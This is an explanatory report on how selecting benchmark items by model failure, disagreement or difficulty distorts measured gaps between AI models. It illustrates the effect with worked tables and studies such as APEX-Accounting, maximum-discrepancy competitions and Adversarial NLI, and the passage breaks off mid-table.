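# Selecting benchmark items by model failure, disagreement or difficulty: what it does to measured gaps between AI models

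## What a measured gap between two models refers to

A benchmark is a standard test for AI models, made up of a set of questions or tasks, a way of marking each answer, and a rule that turns the marks into a score. Researchers typically adopt one as a shared framework for comparing models (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, 2025). Readers usually take away the comparison. If model A scored 90% and model B scored 88%, they conclude that A is somewhat better.

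Some builders choose the questions for a benchmark based on how models did on them. They drop a question because most models answer it correctly, or keep one because a particular model got it wrong or because two models disagreed. The choice of questions then depends on the same kind of results that the benchmark will be used to measure. The difference in score between two models on the chosen questions can be several times the difference on all the questions the builders wrote. It can also be smaller, or favour the other model.

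In this report, an item is one question or task, marked right or wrong unless stated otherwise. A model's accuracy is the share of items it gets right. The gap between two models is the difference between their accuracies on the same items, in percentage points.

### From candidate items to a score

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) describes from start to finish how the data company Mercor and the finance company Ramp built a test of bookkeeping work. Forty-two accounting experts, with a median of 11 years' experience, helped to build fictional companies, which the paper calls worlds, each with its own accounts, spreadsheets and PDFs frozen at a month-end. The experts then wrote tasks, such as reconciling two ledgers. For each task they also wrote a reference solution and a list of pass-or-fail criteria, about 14 on average.

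A second expert then reviewed each task, and an automated check screened for defects. Later, accountants answered 20 of the tasks, which they had never seen, using only the company files. They disagreed with the reference solution on one.

Between the reviews and that last check, the builders also narrowed the pool using model scores. Leading models scored consistently high on the 599 candidate tasks, "leaving little headroom to separate them". So the builders took every world with at least 16 approved tasks and ranked these worlds by the average score of three models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) on each world's 16 hardest tasks. They kept the ten lowest-scoring worlds, 160 tasks in all.

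Nine models then attempted every task eight times, and another model judged the answers against the criteria. The headline score is the percentage of criteria met, averaged over three of the eight attempts. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came first with 56.4% and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 second with 52.6%, a gap of 3.8 points.

The 599 tasks are the candidate pool, meaning everything the builders collected or wrote before they dropped any item because of model results. The three models whose scores decided which tasks stayed are filter models, and together they form a filter panel. The retained share, the fraction of the pool that was kept, was a little over a quarter. Discarding a task because its answer is wrong is different from this filtering, because reviewers would make the same decision if no model had ever attempted the task.

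### Why builders drop solved items

When every leading model scores 98% or 99%, a few items decide the order, and a slightly different set might have reversed it. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that anyone has reached. To measure saturation, they divided the difference between the first- and fifth-ranked models by its standard error, the amount by which that difference would typically vary from one draw of items to another. They then used this ratio, R, to compute an index, exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the difference shrinks relative to its standard error. Of 60 language-model benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more. The index can also be high when all the leading models have similarly low scores.

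If the test was valid, saturation may mean that models have mastered the task. But a benchmark builder who wants to know which of two strong models is better learns little from items that both answer correctly, and those items cost money to run. The APEX-Accounting leaderboard took 11,520 attempts for 160 tasks, and the full pool of 599 would have taken about 43,000.

Dropping solved items is therefore a sensible and common way to save effort. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) discards items that models answer correctly more than 95% of the time. *OckBench* (2025), a test of how efficiently models reason, removes items that either nearly all or almost none of the models in a seed set solve.

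Akhtar and colleagues list larger test sets alongside harder examples as ways to regain resolution, and they found that benchmarks with more items tended to be less saturated. Makers of educational tests also screen items by results, as Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position*. They try out their questions on a representative sample of test-takers before using them, and one of their aims is to cover a range of difficulty. A filter panel of three frontier models is a much narrower sample, and it may include a model that the benchmark later ranks. Claude Opus 4.8 helped to filter the accounting tasks and then came fourth on the leaderboard.

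### Which tasks the gap describes

Nearly everyone who looks at a score on those 160 accounting tasks wants to learn about a wider set of tasks, such as the ones accountants ordinarily do. The target population is the wider set that the score is meant to support a claim about.

A benchmark's items are often only loosely linked to the ability they are meant to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* and describe their items as a sample from a much larger conceptual set. One of their examples is GSM8K, a well-known mathematics test. It is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning, and it does so by giving models grade-school word problems and checking for an exact match with the reference answer. Many other word problems could have been used. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks used random sampling for any of their items,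 and 7.0% used it for all of them. All but that 7.0% depend to some degree on the builders' judgement or on what was available. For instance, a benchmark made from a school competition that forbids calculators contains numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so scores on it would not predict how models cope with larger numbers.

The US standards agency NIST distinguishes two readings of a benchmark score in *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of its publication AI 800-3. Benchmark accuracy is accuracy on the fixed set of questions, while generalized accuracy is accuracy across the broader universe of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy even when the evidence is too weak to show a difference in generalized accuracy.

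Selecting items by model results adds a third set between these two. A published gap is measured on the items that the builders kept. Readers can't infer the gap in the candidate pool from it unless they know what the builders dropped. To infer the gap in the target population, they also need the pool to represent that population.

The accounting test illustrates, on a small scale, how much a measured gap can depend on the choice of items. The eleventh-hardest world became a public practice set of ten tasks. Claude Fable 5 led Muse Spark 1.1 by 15.5 points on this set, compared with 3.8 on the main test. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol trailed Muse Spark by about a point on the main test but led it by about ten on the practice set. Both sets of figures are accurate for their own tasks, but ten tasks set in a single law firm are far too few to rank models, and chance may explain most of the change.

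### Prior features and outcomes

Every benchmark leaves something out, so selection as such is no defect. What matters is the information that builders use when they choose.

Benchmark builders can select items by a feature known before any model takes the test, such as the subject, the school level or the time a person needs. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of professional work, did this. It selected the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, then the occupations within each sector that earn the most in total and are mostly digital. This gave 44 occupations and 1,320 tasks. GPT-4o labeled the activities of each occupation as digital or not, but how well any model could do the work did not affect the choice of occupations.

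Selection on the outcome means keeping or dropping an item because of how models performed on it, as in the cut from 599 accounting tasks to 160. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) complain that benchmark builders often pick tasks that current models struggle with, and cite Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, as one example. Their own study, for the evaluation organisation METR, rates tasks by how long skilled people take to complete them.

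A feature of tasks that is known before any model is run can still be closely related to results. Kwa and colleagues found that models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, so a test restricted to long tasks will produce lower scores and perhaps a different gap. That gap still has a clear meaning, because it is the gap on long tasks, and another team could check it by writing new ones. "Tasks on which three particular models did badly in 2026" is much harder to use as a description of work that anybody needs done, and a second team could not write new examples without running the same models.

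Difficulty labels assigned in advance can be poor guides to which items are hard for models. NIST estimated the difficulty of questions in GPQA-Diamond, a science test, from the results of 22 models, and found only a weak relationship with the question writers' difficulty labels. A builder who wants items that are hard for models has to look at models' results or accept a good deal of guesswork.

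### A table of 1,000 items

The effect of selection on a gap can be worked out by counting items. For example, two models, A and B, might each answer every item in a candidate pool of 1,000 once.

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 840 | 60 | 900 |
| A wrong | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 880 | 120 | 1,000 |

A scores 90% and B scores 88%, so the gap is 2 points. The discordant items are the 100 that only one model gets right. A gets 60 of them right and B gets the other 40.

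Now keep any subset of the pool, chosen by any rule. A's correct answers in it are the items both got right plus those only A got right. B's are the items both got right plus those only B got right. Subtract one from the other and the shared items cancel, which leaves an identity that holds for every selected set:

gap = (items only A got right − items only B got right) / items kept

In the full pool this is (60 − 40) / 1,000, or 2 points. Items on which the models agree have no effect on the numerator. They count only in the denominator, where they dilute the difference. (Where items carry partial credit, as in the accounting test, the numerator becomes the sum of the item-by-item score differences, and the rest of the reasoning is the same.)

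Suppose that builders keep a fraction s of the items both models solved, a of those only A solved, b of those only B solved, and f of those neither solved. The gap becomes

gap = (60a − 40b) / (840s + 60a + 40b + 60f)

If all four fractions are equal, they cancel, and the gap stays at 2 points no matter how small the retained share is. Otherwise, the gap will generally change.

| What the builders drop | Items kept | A | B | Gap |
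|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 90.0% | 88.0% | +2.0 |
| 800 of the 840 items both got right | 200 | 50.0% | 40.0% | +10.0 |
| Half of the discordant items on each side | 950 | 91.6% | 90.5% | +1.1 |
| Half of the items only A got right | 970 | 89.7% | 90.7% | −1.0 |

Dropping solved items makes the gap five times as wide, although A is still ahead by the same 20 items. The order of the models does not change, because the sign of the gap depends only on the items that exactly one model solved. The order would reverse only if builders kept the items that only A solved at less than two-thirds of the rate at which they kept the items that only B solved, so that 60a fell below 40b. A filter model with strengths similar to A's could cause this by accident.

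Two published averages are not enough to work out how selecting items would change the gap between two models. Suppose model A scores 90% and model B scores 88% on 1,000 items. They could differ on 20 items, all solved only by A, or on 220 items, with 120 solved only by A and 100 only by B. If builders dropped every item that both models solved, the gap would be 16.7 percentage points in the first case and 9.1 in the second. Jiang and colleagues argue that benchmark builders should publish results item by item, and making this sort of calculation possible is one reason to do so.

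The gap is also subject to sampling error. The difference between the models is +1 on 60 items, −1 on 40 and 0 on the other 900. If the 1,000 items are a random draw from a large target population, the standard error of the gap is about 1 point, and a 95% interval runs from just above 0 to just below 4. More items would narrow that interval but would not remove the effect of selecting items.

Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) showed this in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, using conversations in which users had rated every response from a language model. They drew samples in which responses that users had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as the others, then estimated average satisfaction as if they had sampled at random. The estimates were off by a moderate amount, and the error persisted as the samples grew. The 95% intervals contained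 the true value far less than 95% of the time. Over-sampling bad results always lowers the estimate of a single average, which is what they measured. The direction of the error in a gap between two models depends on which cells lose the most items.

Contamination is a different problem, in which test items or near copies leak into a model's training data and the model can answer from memory. It moves items from a "wrong" cell of the table to a "right" one, whereas selection removes some items and leaves the rest in their cells. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, ranked 47 public models on original and reworded items and found the two rankings almost identical (rank correlation 0.997).

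## Choosing items on which models disagree

Some builders run two models on a pool of questions and keep only those on which the results differ. In the table of 1,000 items, that leaves the 100 discordant ones, on which A scores 60% and B scores 40%. The gap grows from 2 points in the full pool to 20 points in this subset.

### Dividing by the disagreement rate

A leads B by 20 items in both sets. The only change is that 20 is now a fraction of 100 items instead of 1,000. If d is the disagreement rate, meaning the share of the pool that exactly one of the two models gets right, then

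gap on the disagreement set = gap in the pool / d

Here d is 10%, so the gap grows tenfold. Since d is never negative, A remains ahead. This holds if the builder keeps all the discordant items, and holds on average if the builder keeps a random sample of them.

Two models' accuracies alone don't determine d. At 90% and 88%, d can range from 2% to 22%, so the gap on the disagreement set can range from 100 points down to 9.1. For given accuracies, the gap is wider when the models share more of their mistakes. Two versions of the same model could therefore have a larger gap than two unrelated models with the same pair of accuracies.

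In practice, many pairs of models disagree often enough to keep the multiplier below ten. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (*Masked by Consensus*, 2026) ran three small open models on five sets of factual and mathematical questions. For each pair of models, exactly one was correct on 14% to 30% of the questions, so the gap on those questions alone would be about three to seven times the gap on the full set. Renard, Laugel and Detyniecki (*Understanding Prediction Discrepancies in Machine Learning Classifiers*, 2021) trained pools of classifiers whose performance differed by less than 5% and found disagreement on 10.64% to 28.81% of cases, depending on the dataset. They counted a case if any classifier in the pool differed from the rest, so a single pair would disagree on at most that share of cases, and usually less.

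A looser rule is to keep every item that at least one of the two models failed. In the table, this adds the 60 items that neither model solved, for 160 in all. A scores 37.5% and B scores 25%, a gap of 12.5 points. The divisor is now 16%, the share of the pool that at least one model failed.

### A wider gap on the same evidence

Keeping only the items on which two models disagree can widen the gap between them from 2 points to 20. The wider gap is almost no stronger as evidence, because the margin of error grows along with it.

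| Items kept | Number | A | B | Gap (points) | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 90.0% | 88.0% | 2.0 | ±2.0 |
| At least one model failed | 160 | 37.5% | 25.0% | 12.5 | ±12.1 |
| Exactly one model failed | 100 | 60.0% | 40.0% | 20.0 | ±19.2 |

McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947, is a standard way to compare two sets of right-or-wrong results on the same items. It uses only the discordant items. If the models were equally good, each of those items would be as likely to go to A as to B, and the test measures how surprising the actual split would then be. The statistic is the squared difference between the two counts divided by their sum:

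(60 − 40)² / (60 + 40) = 4

The value is 4 in all three rows of the table because all three sets contain the same 60 and 40 items. If the two models were equally good, a value this large would occur about 4.6% of the time (5.7% by an exact calculation), so the evidence that A is better is borderline in each set.

If a pool ten times as large had discordant items split 600 to 400, the statistic would be 40, and there would be little doubt that A was better. The gap on the disagreement set would still be 20 points, so that figure means little without the number of discordant items.

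### Why the two models' results are perfectly opposed

On every item in a disagreement set, one of the two models is right and the other is wrong. The correlation between their results is therefore −1 for any pair of models.

This is true even if the models' errors are unrelated. Suppose A and B have the same accuracies as before, 90% and 88%, but fail independently. B then solves 88% of the 900 items that A solves (792) and 88% of the 100 that A fails (88), so A's result gives no information about B's. If we keep only the 196 items on which they differ (108 that only A solves and 88 that only B solves), B is wrong whenever A is right.

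Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox. When two things are unrelated in a population, selecting a sample by a rule that depends on both can make them related in the sample. The distortion is greater in the 1,000-item table because A and B tend to fail the same items in the pool. B solves 93% of the items that A solves but only 40% of those that A fails.

A disagreement set makes it easy to overestimate how well two models complement each other. A system that sent each item to a model that could solve it, if either could, would beat A by 4 points on the full pool (94% against 90%) but by 40 points on the disagreement set (100% against 60%).

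The scores on a disagreement set also don't show how good the models are, because they always add up to 100%. Two weak models that score 10% and 8% on a pool of 1,000 items could have 60 items that only the first solves and 40 that only the second solves. They would then score 60% and 40% on their disagreement set, as A and B do.

### When other models choose the items

Keeping only the items on which models A and B disagree does not change which of them scores higher. If the builder instead keeps the items on which two other models, C and D, disagree, the order of A and B can reverse.

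Perhaps most of the 60 items that only A solves are chemistry questions that C and D also both solve, while most of the 40 that only B solves are long calculations that C solves but D doesn't. The items on which C and D disagree might then include only 15 of A's 60 but 30 of B's 40, along with 130 that A and B both solve and 25 that neither solves. On these 200 items, A scores 72.5% and B scores 80%, so B leads by 7.5 points, although A leads by 2 points in the pool.

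A larger filter panel avoids this problem for its own members if the builder keeps every item that some of them solve and others fail. The set then includes every item on which panel members A and B differ, so they keep their order and the gap between them is divided by the share of items retained.

That protection covers only the models on the panel. Suppose a newer model, E, solves everything that A solves and also half of the 60 items that A and B both fail. E scores 93% on the pool and A scores 90%, but both score 60% on the items where A and B disagree. E's whole advantage was on items that the builder dropped because A and B both failed them. Benchmarks usually stay in use after newer models come out, so this can easily happen.

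### Maximum discrepancy competition

The most developed method of choosing items by disagreement began in research on human vision. In *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition*, Wang and Simoncelli (2008) compared formulas that predict how good a distorted picture looks to people. Even thousands of test pictures cover almost none of all possible pictures, so they used a computer to generate the pictures on which two formulas differed most.

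They started from a photograph with some noise added. The computer altered it in two ways, once to raise the second formula's score as far as possible and once to lower it as far as possible, while holding the first formula's score fixed. This produced two pictures that the first formula rated as equally good and the second rated as very different. They then swapped the formulas and repeated the procedure. They showed people each pair and asked which picture looked better. If people can easily tell, the formula that rated the two as equal must be missing a difference in quality that people can see.

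Wang and Simoncelli compared mean squared error, which averages the squared differences between pixels, with SSIM, which compares local structure. They used ten photographs and ten levels of noise to make 200 pairs of pictures, and five people judged each pair twice. At medium and high levels of distortion, people found it much easier to choose between pictures with equal mean squared error than between pictures with equal SSIM, so SSIM matched their judgments better. Wang and Simoncelli warned that this kind of test can show that a model is wrong but can't prove that one is right, that it should complement ordinary testing, and that the pictures may be highly unnatural.

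Later versions search a large pool of existing items instead of making new ones. In *I Am Going MAD*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) compared 11 image classifiers on 168,000 Flickr photographs. For each of the 55 pairs of classifiers, they took the photographs on which both were at least 80% confident and picked the 30 whose two predicted labels were furthest apart in meaning. A photograph that one classifier labels a dog and the other a watermelon ranks above one that they label as two breeds of dog. Five volunteers then checked both labels on each of the 1,650 selected photographs.

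Only 53.5% of the photographs were discordant in the sense used in the 1,000-item table, with exactly one of the two labels right. Both labels were right for 32.9%, usually because the photograph showed two objects, and both were wrong for 13.6%. When there are more than two possible answers, two different answers can both be wrong.

Feng, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition*, adapted the method to eight language models:

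1. They collected 3,000 instructions in each of four areas (scientific knowledge, mathematical reasoning, writing and coding) and used an automatic rewriting method to expand them to 30,000 per area.
2. Every model answered every instruction.
3. For each of the 28 pairs of models, they chose the ten instructions on which the two answers were least similar in meaning. To get a varied set, they penalised instructions that resembled ones they had already picked.
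4. Thirteen postgraduate volunteers compared the answers, choosing the better one or declaring a tie. This took 280 comparisons per area.
5. They turned the results into Elo ratings, the system that chess players use.

Seven of the models were also ranked on mathematical reasoning, once by the competition and once with randomly selected instructions. Both rankings were compared with the models' order by accuracy on GSM8K, the school mathematics test from which the instructions came. The competition reproduced that order except that the bottom two models swapped places. With random selection, the model that should have come second came fifth. The competition also spread the ratings much more widely, with 355 points between first and last, compared with 81 under random selection.

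*Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) ranks reward models, which score a language model's answers to guide its training, on cases where they disagree most. The researchers had ten reward models score five answers to each of 1,000 prompts. After putting the scores on a common scale, they measured how strongly each reward model preferred one answer to another. For each of the 45 pairs of reward models, they kept the ten cases in which these preferences differed most. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then decided which answer was better in each of these 450 cases, compared with the 10,000 decisions needed to judge every pair of answers to every prompt.

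Luo and colleagues repeated the whole procedure five times with newly drawn prompts and answers, and the ranking barely changed. When they picked ten cases per pair at random instead, the rankings varied much more. This is expected because if two models disagree on 10% of a pool, ten random items will contain on average one item on which they disagree, and a single item is very little evidence of which model is better.

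### What the competition is good for, and what its win rates leave out

The argument for this method is that it reduces the cost of judging answers. Running models on a large pool of items is usually much cheaper than paying people to mark the results. If two models give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so marking it doesn't help distinguish them. Benchmark builders can identify these items without knowing the correct answers and spend their whole marking budget on items on which the models disagree. The number of judgements depends only on the number of models and the number of items chosen for each pair, so a bigger pool doesn't increase it.

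Choosing items on which models disagree is also a good way to find mistakes. The classifier competition found photographs in which a classifier confidently reported a snorkel because the scene was underwater. Luo and colleagues trained a reward model on 4,500 cases that the competition had selected. Its overall score on a separate benchmark rose from 0.568 to 0.599, although it got worse in two of the six categories.

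Choosing items on which models disagree is a good way to rank models or find their faults on a small budget, but the win rates on those items are a poor guide to how far apart the models are.

A win rate on items where two models disagree doesn't measure how often they disagree. If model A wins seven of ten such items and model B wins three, A leads by 40 points on those items, whether the models disagree on 2% of the full pool or 30%.

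The selected items are also the most extreme disagreements, and each model's share of wins on these may differ from its share on ordinary ones. Feng and colleagues kept ten instructions out of 30,000 for each pair of models. A model that is usually right but occasionally goes badly wrong could lose most of the extreme cases while winning most of the others. The guarantee about the sign of the gap would then no longer apply. In the classifier competition, for example, VGG16BN finished above ResNet101 despite being 4 points less accurate on ImageNet, the standard test. Wang and colleagues suggest that networks like VGG16BN may cope better with hard images, but the photographs were new as well as specially selected, so either difference could have changed the order. They acknowledge that the method "cannot give an absolute performance measure".

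The ratings also don't preserve the relative sizes of the accuracy gaps. In the mathematics comparison by Feng and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo was 15.4 points more accurate than OpenChat-3.5 on GSM8K and rated 25 points higher. GPT-3.5-Turbo was only 2.6 points more accurate than ChatGLM3-6B but rated 61 points higher. Some of this is probably noise, since each pair of models had only ten comparisons, but readers still couldn't work out the accuracies from the ratings.

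The best reward model agreed with the judge in 91.6% of its cases and the worst in 24.9%. These percentages cover only cases in which two reward models strongly disagreed, so they don't measure overall accuracy. When two reward models prefer opposite answers, exactly one of them can agree with the judge, so the average over all ten has to be close to 50%, and it is 49.9%. The worst model usually disagreed with the judge in these cases, but it could still be right about most ordinary pairs of answers, where the reward models tend to agree.

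Finally, each pair of models is compared on a different set of items. Model A's win rates against B and C come from different items, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the gap between B and C.

Builders can favour items on which models disagree and still estimate results for the whole pool if they choose items at random with known probabilities. Turrin, Okanovic and colleagues (2026), in *Which LLM to pick?*, do this for prompts that arrive one at a time. Their system gives each prompt a higher chance of annotation when the models' answers vary more and when the best model is still unclear. It then divides each model's measured loss by that chance, so that the prompts it favours don't count for too much. Prompts that all the models answer identically are never worth annotating, because they would add the same loss to every model. Across 10 datasets and more than 130 models, the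 system needed up to 71.67% fewer annotations than competing methods to find the best model or one close to it.

### Using disagreement to isolate an effect

*Masked by Consensus* (April 2026) uses disagreement sets for a different purpose. Ashuach and colleagues tested whether a language model has information about its own chances of answering correctly that an outside observer can't get. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from a model's internal activity as it read a question whether its answer would be right. They trained a second probe to make the same prediction about the first model from a different model's activity on the same question. If the first probe does better, the first model has some private information about itself.

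There was little sign of this on the full test sets. The outside probe was about as good on factual questions for two of the three models, and as good in mathematics for all three. Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between the models was hiding the effect. The models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so an outside probe could do well just by detecting signs that its own model would succeed.

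So they tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, the model's own probe now did better in all nine combinations of model and dataset. In mathematics it still had no advantage.

They trained the probes on the full data and used the disagreement sets only for testing, because training on the disagreement sets would have introduced what they call "a perfect negative correlation" between the two models' results, another instance of Berkson's paradox. A probe could then have learned to detect when the outside model would succeed and predict the opposite.

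Testing on those questions still puts the outside probe at a disadvantage. Whatever it has learned about its own model's success points the wrong way on every one of them. This probably makes the measured advantage larger than it would be on questions chosen without regard to the results. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the outside probes had the same handicap in mathematics and lost nothing by it. (The evidence there is thinner for one of the two datasets, GSM1K, which had only 142 to 216 disagreements per pair.)

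The advantage was small. Ashuach and colleagues measured it in AUC, the probability that a probe scores a question the model gets right higher than one it gets wrong. When they added a fourth, larger model, the advantage, averaged across the network's layers, was between 0.015 and 0.034 on the two biggest factual datasets. On the third factual dataset, Mintaka, it was statistically significant for only one of the four models.

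The study therefore supports the claim that these models have some private information about whether they will get a factual question right. But when Ashuach and colleagues tested the full question sets, a model's own probe was not the better predictor for most of the models, so the advantage on the disagreement set can't be assumed to hold for factual questions in general. The full-set advantage also can't be estimated by multiplying the disagreement-set advantage by the disagreement rate, although that would work for a gap in accuracy. AUC compares pairs of questions, including pairs with one question inside the disagreement set and one outside it, so it isn't an average that can be split between the two groups.

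## Choosing items that a particular model failed

A simple way to build a hard test is to run one strong model on a pool of questions and keep the ones it gets wrong. In the table of 1,000 items, model B fails 120. Model A solves 60 of those, so on a test made of B's failures, A scores 50% and B scores zero. If the builder filters with A instead, the test consists of A's 100 failures. B solves 40 of them, so B scores 40% and A scores zero.

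| Items kept | Number | A | B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 90.0% | 88.0% | +2.0 |
| B's failures | 120 | 50.0% | 0.0% | +50.0 |
| A's failures | 100 | 0.0% | 40.0% | −40.0 |

The choice of filter model determines which model scores higher. Unlike a disagreement set, a set of B's failures excludes every item that only B solved. Even a program that answered at random would outscore B on this set.

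### Comparing models that did not do the filtering

Even if a builder uses B's failures only to compare other models, the selection can change their order. Suppose model C solves 80% of the pool and its mistakes are independent of B's. C then solves 80% of B's failures too, or 96 of the 120, while A solves 60. C leads A by 30 points on this set, although A leads C by 10 points in the pool.

A outscores C on the 880 items that B solves, getting 840 right to C's 704, but the builder has dropped all of these items. On the remaining items, all of which B failed, a model loses marks only for mistakes it shares with B, and A shares more of these than C does.

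Bowman and Dahl (2021) point out in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that a new model can then top the leaderboard by making fewer errors than the filter model or just by making different ones. This gives developers an incentive to, for instance, train a model only on text that the filter model never saw, so that the two share fewer mistakes. They also note that filtering can remove whole skills from a test. If the filter model has mastered negation, few items about negation remain, and a later model that handles negation badly loses almost no points.

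### Bowman's argument

Samuel Bowman, a language-model researcher then at New York University, made the case more bluntly in a set of slides. Bowman, in *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, is concerned with datasets built entirely from examples on which a specific system fails. His argument has five steps:

1. The filter model scores zero on such a set, however good it is.
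2. Models that are similar enough to the filter model also score low.
3. The ranking therefore depends partly on how much each model resembles the filter model. Bowman calls such patterns "ranking artifacts", and concludes that the set can't measure how good models are relative to each other.
4. The first step applies to anything that makes at least one error or debatable judgment. People make errors, so a builder could also collect a set on which some humans score 0%.
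5. If a method can give competent humans a score of 0%, its scores don't measure absolute ability either.

Bowman calls the method "unfixably broken as a way of creating benchmark test sets".

The first step is simple arithmetic, as long as the filter model gives the same answers when it retakes the test. The second depends on real models sharing many mistakes, which they may or may not do. The third also requires the effect of those shared mistakes to be large relative to the differences in ability between models. If resembling the filter model lowers a model's score by two points and the models differ in ability by twenty, the ranking will stay the same.

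### A reversal between BERT and RoBERTa

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, built a test that can be used to check the second and third steps. The task, natural language inference, is to read a passage and decide whether a statement about it is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. Paid workers received a passage and one of these labels, and wrote a statement to fit. A model then tried to label the statement. If the model succeeded, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds. If the model failed, other people checked the worker's label. The test sets contain only statements that the model got wrong and that passed this check.

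The filter model was BERT in the first round and RoBERTa, a stronger model of similar design, in the second and third. Nie and colleagues also report scores for versions of both models trained on the same data, so differences in training data don't affect the comparison. Scores on MNLI, an earlier test of the same task, show how the two models compare without filtering.

| Test set | Filter model | BERT | RoBERTa | RoBERTa's lead |
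|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | None | 86.7% | 90.8% | +4.1 |
| Round 1 | BERT | 0.0% | 47.6% | +47.6 |
| Round 2 | RoBERTa | 28.9% | 25.4% | −3.5 |
| Round 3 | RoBERTa | 28.8% | 22.1% | −6.7 |

RoBERTa's lead over BERT is more than ten times as large on items BERT failed as on MNLI. On items RoBERTa failed, BERT leads in both the second and third rounds. Its second-round lead could be chance, since that set has only 1,000 items, but its third-round lead is too large for that.

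With three balanced labels, random guessing would score about 33%, which is better than either model did in rounds 2 and 3. RoBERTa did not score zero there because Nie and colleagues trained several copies of it and picked one at random each time a worker submitted a statement, so a single copy can correctly label some of the statements that fooled the others. The version with the same training data as the filter models scored 19.3% in round 2, and its successor scored 20.4% in round 3. Nie and colleagues infer that the workers had found weaknesses common to this class of model, which is what Bowman's second step predicts. BERT's scores also suggest this, because it took no part in rounds 2 and 3 but still did worse than guessing on statements that workers had written to fool RoBERTa, a closely related model.

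### Filtering four datasets with 18 models

Two filter models are too few to show how rankings depend on the filter. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tried 18 in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. Their models were tiny by 2026 standards, with 45 million to 1.5 billion parameters. But the researchers ran every combination of filter model and tested model, so they could change the filter while keeping the pool and the tested models the same.

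They used AFLite, an algorithm from 2020 that removes easy items. It works roughly like this:

1. Train the filter model briefly on a small part of the task's training data. Then record its internal representation of every item, which is a long list of numbers.
2. Fit a simple classifier that predicts the right answer from these numbers, using a random part of the training items. Have it answer the items it has not seen. Repeat this many times with different random parts.
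3. For each item, compute the share of these classifiers that answered correctly. Drop the items for which this share reaches a set threshold.
4. Repeat the whole process on the remaining items until a round removes very few.

Phang and colleagues changed the algorithm so that it fitted the classifiers only to training items, then applied the same rule for dropping items to the test set. In most cases the first round alone removed more than half of the test items.

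Of the four datasets, MNLI and SNLI test natural language inference, while Cosmos QA and SocialIQA contain multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. Phang and colleagues fully trained all 18 models on each task, separately from the brief training for the filter, and tested them on every filtered set. They averaged the results over several runs.

Filtering with stronger models produced sets that were harder for nearly all models. On MNLI, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, a version of DeBERTa, no model scored above 45%.

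The rankings also depended on which model was used as the filter, even excluding cases where the filter and the tested model shared a pretrained base. The changes were greatest on MNLI and SNLI. On Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, models that did well on the full set still tended to do well after filtering, though not in a consistent order.

When the filter and the tested model did share a base, the tested model almost always fell in the ranking, usually by several places. The exceptions were the weakest models, which had no room to fall, and no model rose. The filter was a collection of simple classifiers built on a partly trained copy of the model, so the filtering did not guarantee that the finished model would fail. The drops are therefore good evidence that related models share mistakes.

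The evidence for Bowman's third step is more mixed. Phang and colleagues note that a strong filter leaves many items on which models are close to guessing, so small differences in luck can move a model several places in the ranking. This noise differs from the ranking artifacts Bowman describes, which are predictable, and a larger test set would reduce it. The experiment shows a systematic penalty for models related to the filter model and considerable instability among the others, but it doesn't show how much of that instability comes from resemblance to the filter model.

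In rounds 2 and 3 of the existing Adversarial NLI sets, the largest DeBERTa models scored clearly higher than the rest, most of which scored near chance. RoBERTa-Large, the filter model, scored markedly below chance. Large differences in ability can therefore still show in scores after filtering, at least among models that are not closely related to the filter model.

Bowman is one of the four authors of this experiment, and its conclusions are milder than those in his slides. In the version published a year later, Phang and colleagues (2022) also altered the wording of existing examples to make models fail, again found that rankings could be unstable, and advised researchers to "tread carefully". (They also found that AFLite favours items on which human annotators disagree.)

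### Why filtering can make gaps smaller

On MNLI, strong filters narrowed the gap between the best and worst models, whereas the set of failures in round 1 exaggerated the gap between BERT and RoBERTa. The best and worst of the 18 MNLI models were 30.6 points apart before filtering, and with strong filters all 18 scored between about 35% and 45%. Much of that drop comes from one very weak model. But the other 17 were 11.5 points apart before filtering, and they didn't spread out even though filtering had removed most of the items they all solved.

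A strong filter model also solves many of the items that separate good models from worse ones. Suppose that a third model, F, filters the pool of 1,000:

| Items in the pool | Number | F solves | F fails (kept) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both A and B right | 840 | 820 | 20 |
| Only A right | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Only B right | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Neither right | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 920 | 80 |

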